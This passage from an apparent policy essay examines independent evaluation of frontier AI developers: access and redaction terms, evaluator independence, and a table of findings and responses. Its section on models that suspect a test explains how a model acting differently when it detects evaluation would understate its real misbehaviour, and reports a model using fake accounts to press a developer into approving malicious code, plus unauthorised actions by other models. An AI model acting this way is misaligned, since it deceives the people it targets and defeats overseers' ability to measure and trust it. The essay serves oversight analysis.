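Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused to attest to something, and to explain how this limits its conclusions. That makes a refusal damaging to OpenAI, because readers will suspect the worst. The damage depends on how much detail Apollo can give. "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement about testing" would worry readers much more than a general note that some interviews were unusable.

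Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because the assessors get selected access rather than an employee's access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will publish some of what it learns, but its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but through private feedback.

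The terms of these projects differ more than the shared label of "independent evaluation" suggests.

| Project | Main access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of 20 October | Internal version of Anthropic's August report | Veto and unlimited redaction, neither used |
| METR's assessment of 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of any non-public information, used heavily |
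| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Offices, laptops and tools similar to those of internal risk staff | No veto; redaction only in narrow categories |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Redaction of confidential information; approval of unconfirmed staff statements |

### How much of the evidence readers need

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had proposed minimum terms in September. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company, keep full editorial control and have the same access as highly privileged employees. It also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, let them say where they disagree with one another, and let them speak directly to the board. It says evaluators need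 protection from lawsuits and from losing their funding when they reach an unflattering conclusion.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini and Miles Brundage, as well as staff of organisations that evaluate developers or hope to. They would benefit from better access, but they also know from experience which terms hinder evaluations.

Anthropic's October terms come fairly close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI's terms are further away because its assessors see only "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers. But the conditions are more permissive about redaction than they look. They let a company protect critical interests in intellectual property, and they limit how long the redaction process can take, not how long the information can stay secret. Anthropic could probably have defended many of its November redactions under them.

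Cotra argues that in a field without settled methods, an evaluator should publish as much of its evidence as possible, not only its judgment. Other developers could then copy safety practices that work, which competitors cannot easily discuss in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

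Cotra cites METR's August report on an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as an example of what is possible. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra says a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Six weeks after her essay, her own organisation published an assessment whose readers could not interpret the evidence that well.

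Cotra's strongest reason concerns friendly evaluators, and it applies to METR too. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its record is reassuring, since it has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and suggested that the company had crossed its own threshold. But if an evaluator did soften a conclusion to keep its access, readers would need to see the evidence to notice.

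Developers have serious reasons for withholding some details. A detailed account of how Anthropic accelerated its research would help competitors accelerate theirs, and faster progress is the danger that METR was investigating. A company that expected everything to be published would also show evaluators less. Hospital accreditors made the same argument about candour, and Mowshowitz reluctantly accepts it, preferring a redacted report to none.

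This answer is convincing for some kinds of evidence but not for others. An algorithm that speeds up training could help a rival, but it is harder to see how a rival could benefit from knowing that Anthropic's private estimate was close to two, or from a broad description of what might slow the company down. Commercial and safety concerns lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which concern decided a particular case.

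Byrne's proposal avoids part of the problem, because giving a committee a confidential copy would not help competitors unless it leaked. A second evaluator could also read the same evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR. Neither option would let the wider scientific community check the work, but the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgment. Anthropic could also set a date for releasing redacted material once it had lost its commercial value, although by then the finding might be too old to affect any decision.

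### Models that suspect a test

Even an evaluator with full access and freedom to publish may misjudge a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of testing, and the error could be large.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never in tasks it identifies as likely tests. If it identifies 90% of tests this way, it will break the rule in only 1% of tests. An honest auditor would then report a tenth of the real rate.

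In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and both saw newer models behave better. They disagree about whether training improved or the newer models recognised that they were being evaluated. If the models recognised the evaluation, a repeated test could suggest that a problem had been fixed when it had not. In its August report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

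Test recognition weakens clean results more than adverse ones, because a model may behave well because it detects a test rather than because it is safe. Misbehavior when a model has detected a test is usually a cause for concern, although the model may be treating the scenario as fictional. Records of ordinary internal use are less vulnerable to this problem, since the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo and METR will both have access to records of what OpenAI's models did outside formal tests, which may prove more valuable than permission to run more tests.

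### Findings and what followed

The table sets out the main findings in order. In most cases the developer acted before publication, or had another strong reason to act.

| Finding | What followed | Did publication plausibly cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026: METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Anthropic revises the report | No. It sent METR the revision before METR published |
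| May 2026: METR finds Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate | By August, Anthropic has a new threshold and discusses acceleration | Perhaps in part. More capable models and private advice could also explain it |
| July and August 2026: Anthropic and the UK institute report unauthorised actions by Claude models | Anthropic changes its practices and slows some training; developers pledge to admit evaluators | Probably for the pledges. The incidents alone could explain the repairs |
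| August 2026: Anthropic finds a fourth incident while preparing files for METR | It searches 481 million transcripts and notifies those affected | No. Preparing for the review was enough, though the prospect of publication may have helped |
| November 2026: METR estimates that progress has doubled, with most of the key evidence redacted | A parliamentary committee asks for the evidence and Anthropic refuses | Yes, for the request. It has not yet produced the evidence |
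| November 2026: METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold | Anthropic reportedly pauses its next release | Unknown. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September |
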